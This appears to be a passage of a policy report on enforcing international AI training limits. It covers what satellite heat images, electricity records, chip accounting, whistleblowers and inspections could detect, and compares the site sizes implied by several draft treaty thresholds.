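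Operators can also respond to a search by not cheating at all. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory: a rational operator breaks the rules only if

P < gain / (gain + penalty),

where P is the chance of getting caught. If the operator values success nine times as much as it fears the penalty, P has to reach 90% to deter it. The two-test search in the example, with its 86% chance of success, would deter operators who value the gain up to about six times as much as the penalty. But this holds only if they believe the 86%, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI may accept much worse odds.

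### What an empty search says about a country

Radio astronomers who find nothing can still set an upper limit on how common transmitters are. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025), which reports a search with China's FAST radio telescope, uses two unknowns: the fraction of planetary systems with a transmitter, and the chance that a transmitter's signal is strong enough to detect and falls within the frequencies and hours observed. If that chance is low, the search could find nothing even if transmitters were common.

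For a country, let q be the chance that the search would find any given hidden site. This is the share of the country it covers multiplied by its detection rate there. If there are K hidden sites and the search has a separate chance of finding each, it misses all of them with probability

(1 − q)^K.

Inspectors who find nothing can exclude K sites with 95% confidence if the probability of missing all K is 5% or less. The table shows how many sites they could not exclude.

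| Chance of finding a given site (q) | Largest number of hidden sites not excluded |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 86% | 1 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The 86% row is the two-test search from the worked example. Even with full coverage, finding nothing would not quite rule out a single hidden data centre at the usual standard of confidence. The limits are also too strict if the sites are alike, because whatever hides one from the search may hide them all.

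Each limit applies only to sites of a stated size. A search might have a q of 95% for sites of 40 MW and 10% for sites of 5 MW. Finding nothing would then exclude a 40 MW site, but 28 of the smaller sites could still exist. Together they would draw 140 MW, at least three times as much as the example training run. An announcement that a country has "no hidden data centres" would be misleading unless it also gave the smallest size the search could reliably detect.

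Unresolved candidates weaken the limit further. Wright and colleagues expect the most anomalous stars to set the limits on alien waste heat because astronomers cannot yet rule them out, even though they are presumably natural. Similarly, if a country refuses access to five flagged sites, the inspector has to count all five as possible data centres.

An astronomical limit can also sound stricter than it would be on Earth. Showing that fewer than 1 in 50,000 nearby stars has a Dyson sphere catching 90% of its light is a strong result, but the same fraction of 100,000 large sites would allow two hidden data centres, and even one may be too many for an agreement.

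How much an empty search should change an observer's mind also depends on q. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has one hidden site. After an empty search, that chance should fall to about 3.5% if q is 86%, but only to about 18% if q is 10%. For sites too small for the search to detect, q is close to zero, and the observer learns almost nothing from an empty search.

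Random visits can set a limit even for sites that give off no detectable signal, provided that inspectors can recognise a site from the inside. They work best when there are many small sites. Parshall considers a run of 10^26 FLOP divided among 131 small sites, which could be in any of about 235,000 places. About 5,300 random visits over two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random visits are impractical for finding a single large site, because inspectors would have to visit 95% of the possible places to have the same chance, so a screen for heat or power use is most valuable in that case.

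## How small a site could be found, and what could an agreement rely on?

A search that finds nothing rules out only sites large enough for it to detect, so anyone drafting an agreement needs to know how small a site outsiders could find. Koopmanschap and Barten give the most direct answer so far. They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking newly made ones, and finding hidden ones. As a violation needs fewer chips, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

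### From 100,000 chips to a shipping container

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 MW. They expect satellites to find the two larger sizes if the operator does nothing to hide them. Hiding a site or splitting a training run among many small ones makes detection harder at every size. They conclude that if operators take such steps, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could not be ruled out.

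Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers reveal a 10 MW site, because few other buildings of its size have them. This equipment is economical only above about 5 to 10 MW.

A 1 MW site is more likely to use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same boxes. About 3% of American commercial buildings, or nearly 180,000, have central chillers.

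A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. About 43% of American commercial buildings, or roughly 2.5 million, have packaged units of this kind.

Electricity records become less useful over the same range, because more and more ordinary businesses have a similar steady load. Ordinary data centres are also far more numerous at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

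A sharp thermal camera could still detect the heat of the smaller sites. In the earlier example, 500 square metres of cooling surface removed about 13 MW. At that rate, a 1 MW site needs 38 square metres, enough to fill three of HotSat-1's smallest pixels. A 100 kW site needs about 4 square metres, which would warm one such pixel by about 5 °C, more than twice the smallest difference the satellite could detect. But a supermarket's cooler would look the same in the image, so the search at these sizes is limited by the number of similar buildings, which a better sensor would not reduce.

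### The evidence for the 10 MW line

The 10 MW figure is based on the change in cooling equipment and on one test of Joshua Clymer's classifier for satellite images. The classifier missed all four sites below 10 MW, but the largest of these had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so its real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days needs 3 to 4.5 MW, which is mostly within that range.

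Koopmanschap and Barten argue that one such study is enough to show that a 10 MW site can be detected, but not that smaller sites can't be. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than a researcher with public images could.

The cooling argument may also become outdated. Some new data centres use dry coolers instead of towers, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Newer servers also fit more computing into the same power, with 10 MW of liquid-cooled servers providing about 15,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The 10 MW line would be safer as a rough guide for today's designs than as a treaty term.

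### Which limits could heat and power monitoring enforce?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

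The other three proposals, all from 2025, set higher ceilings. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and computing sites faster than 10^19 FLOP a second. Anthony Aguirre proposes the same limit on runs but would allow sites ten times as fast.

The table shows what site each of these limits corresponds to, using the assumptions behind the example training run. It converts limits on computing speed using an H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers. The last column assumes the operator does not hide the site.

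| Limit | Smallest site that could break it | Power | Could heat and power monitoring find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 17 H100s | About 20 kW | No |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 H100s for 100 days | 0.3–0.45 MW | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 H100s for 100 days | 3–4.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10^19 FLOP a second | 10,000 H100s | 10–15 MW | Borderline |
| 10^27 FLOP | 39,000 H100s for 740 days | 39–60 MW | Probably |
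| 10^20 FLOP a second | 100,000 H100s | 100–150 MW | Very likely |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 H100s for 100 days | 300–450 MW | Very likely |

Heat and power monitoring could therefore help to enforce a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, even if a cheater spread the run over two years. It could do almost nothing to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP or a limit of 16 chips. The two proposals with the highest thresholds for a ban also require licences for runs above 10^25 FLOP and for sites faster than 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP a second (about 100 or 1,000 H100s). Outside monitoring could not reliably enforce those lower limits either.

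A high ceiling may have to be lowered over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and an agreement would have to lower its ceiling at that rate to keep banning the same abilities. A ceiling that starts at 10^27 FLOP would reach about 4 × 10^25 after three years, when a 100-day violation would need 11 to 17 MW. A year later, such a violation would need 4 to 6 MW, below the dividing line, even if chips did not improve. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on training methods.

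### The dispute over satellite images

There is a good case that the largest sites cannot be hidden. Scher and colleagues point out that a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually covers a lot of ground and has substations, and they expect it to have a distinctive heat signature. Sites with hundreds of thousands of chips use as much power as a small city. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve aluminium smelters and desalination plants with similar power needs. Scher and colleagues think that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today, though this may change as governments recognise AI's strategic importance.

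Heim and Pilz were more doubtful in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The federation replies that images can still verify construction and visible equipment, and give a broad estimate of capacity. It recommends using them alongside other sources to verify future agreements.

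In its reply, the federation accepts much of the objection. It agrees that satellite images cannot show chips, and warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find unless their location is already known. Epoch AI's work on cooling equipment has since weakened the point about power, since its estimates of capacity are usually within a factor of 1.4, but an image still cannot show which chips are inside. Heim later co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which lists satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to its main methods, so supporters and sceptics give the images a similar role.

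The claim about the largest sites is probably right for those that companies are building now, which draw up to a gigawatt and take many months to construct. It is less useful for an agreement with a low ceiling, because the smallest site that could break the agreement stays as hard to see even as the largest sites grow and become easier to see. The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 3% to 5% as much power as a gigawatt site, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that.

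### Counting chips

For smaller sites, an agreement would have to rely on evidence that does not depend on size in the same way, such as chip accounting, which compares the number of chips made with the number that known owners hold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million are traced to an owner. These figures seem to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a similar total of about 20 million.

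Of the 4.5 million left over, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers that Epoch AI groups together. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated this "Other" category by about 1 million, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say whether their figures include the correction. If they don't, the untraced total is closer to 3.5 million than 4.5 million.

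Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, and they treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the size of a hidden site. The bound is very loose. A million H100-equivalents could carry out more than 30 of the example runs at once.

Smuggling is a more specific gap, because sales records may list the wrong owner for a smuggled chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It has since added smuggled chips to its ownership data. In September 2026 it reported that trade data were consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion through Malaysia. Smuggled chips are not necessarily in secret training sites.

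Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track which country the chips are in, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company instead of the AI developer that uses them. Five American companies owned 71% of the computing capacity at the end of 2025, so auditing them would account for most of the world's chips quite quickly. The remaining 29% is still about 6 million H100-equivalents.

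Chips not yet made are easier to control. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. If tracking worked, monitors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

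Delay makes that first search larger. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from missing old chips depends on how many there are rather than on their share of the total, which shrinks as new chips are produced.

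Accounts and physical searches work well together because a gap in the accounts shows how much power to look for. If 50,000 H100s were missing and running in one place, they would draw about 50 to 75 MW, so inspectors could concentrate on unexplained loads of that size. If only 500 were missing, a thermal survey would be unlikely to help.

### Insiders and inspectors

People who work on a secret project may report it, however little heat it gives off. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers legal protection, anonymous channels and rewards. They cite a programme run by the American financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their information. In 2016, the bank Merrill Lynch settled one such case for $415 million, and the three people who reported that it had misused customers' money shared $83 million.

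Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to international monitors at every size, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. This seems too optimistic for the small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. If each of n insiders independently has a chance p of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

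If each insider independently has a 1% chance of exposing a project, a project with 200 insiders has an 87% chance of exposure, and one with ten has a 10% chance. Real insiders do not act independently, because an employer can choose loyal people and a scandal can prompt several to speak at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear.

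That report proposes six main layers of verification. Three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The others use security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power inside a data centre. Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The layers that use people could provide some assurance soon, but the technical ones need substantial research before monitors could trust them against a determined state.

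People are especially important for monitoring AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to this research with a notable physical footprint, and that it needs relatively few chips, so a thermal satellite would be unlikely to find a small team developing better training methods.

Inspections can answer questions that outside evidence leaves open. Scher and colleagues say anyone inside a large data centre would recognise it immediately from its server racks and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to ensure none leave. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a similar procedure for American export controls, in which inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with those the owner reported to the government.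 The visits could be scheduled or unannounced.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. So inspectors need a way to choose which places to visit and to check on them between visits.

### What is left for heat and power

Heat and electricity records can help with both tasks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how little time there might be. Its deadlines for registering existing chips roughly match the time each group of chips would need for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP. These times assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which in practice requires 8-bit numbers. That is two and a half times the rate assumed for the example run. The last two columns give Scher and colleagues' ratings for international monitoring.

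| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Not useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Not useful |

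A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete the forbidden run between two Landsat passes. Under such a low ceiling, monitors would have to find the site before the run began instead of waiting to detect its heat. This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to gather satellite images and other intelligence before the treaty takes effect. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need more than three years to reach it, which would leave plenty of time to find the site.

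Scher and colleagues would choose where to inspect by investigating every site with especially high or anomalous power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. This is sensible for large loads because there are few of them. Smaller loads are far more common, so inspectors would have to start with the sites whose power use least fits their stated business, and most visits would still find an ordinary site.

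Declared sites are easier to check because monitors know where to look and what the operator has promised. Satellite images can show whether an operator has added buildings, generators or coolers since the last inspection. Electricity records can show whether a site draws much more than its declared equipment should need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes power meters inside the site as part of compute accounting. Inspectors would add up the declared jobs and check that no large amount of computing is unaccounted for. Because a meter alone could miss a lot of hidden computing, they would also repeat some of the declared calculations.

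Remote monitoring is best suited to checking that a site is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that operators turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, with continuous checks that they stay off. If a site should draw almost nothing, a reading of several megawatts clearly justifies a visit, and nobody has to convert it into FLOP. Thermal images could provide some of these checks between visits, and an electricity meter could do so day and night, in any weather.

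Electricity monitoring needs help from a country's utilities, but Scher and colleagues think governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is generally less sensitive. An agreement could require members to disclose every load above a few megawatts and let inspectors visit any site whose load the owner could not explain. It should not require proof of AI training before a visit, because heat and power records can rarely provide it.
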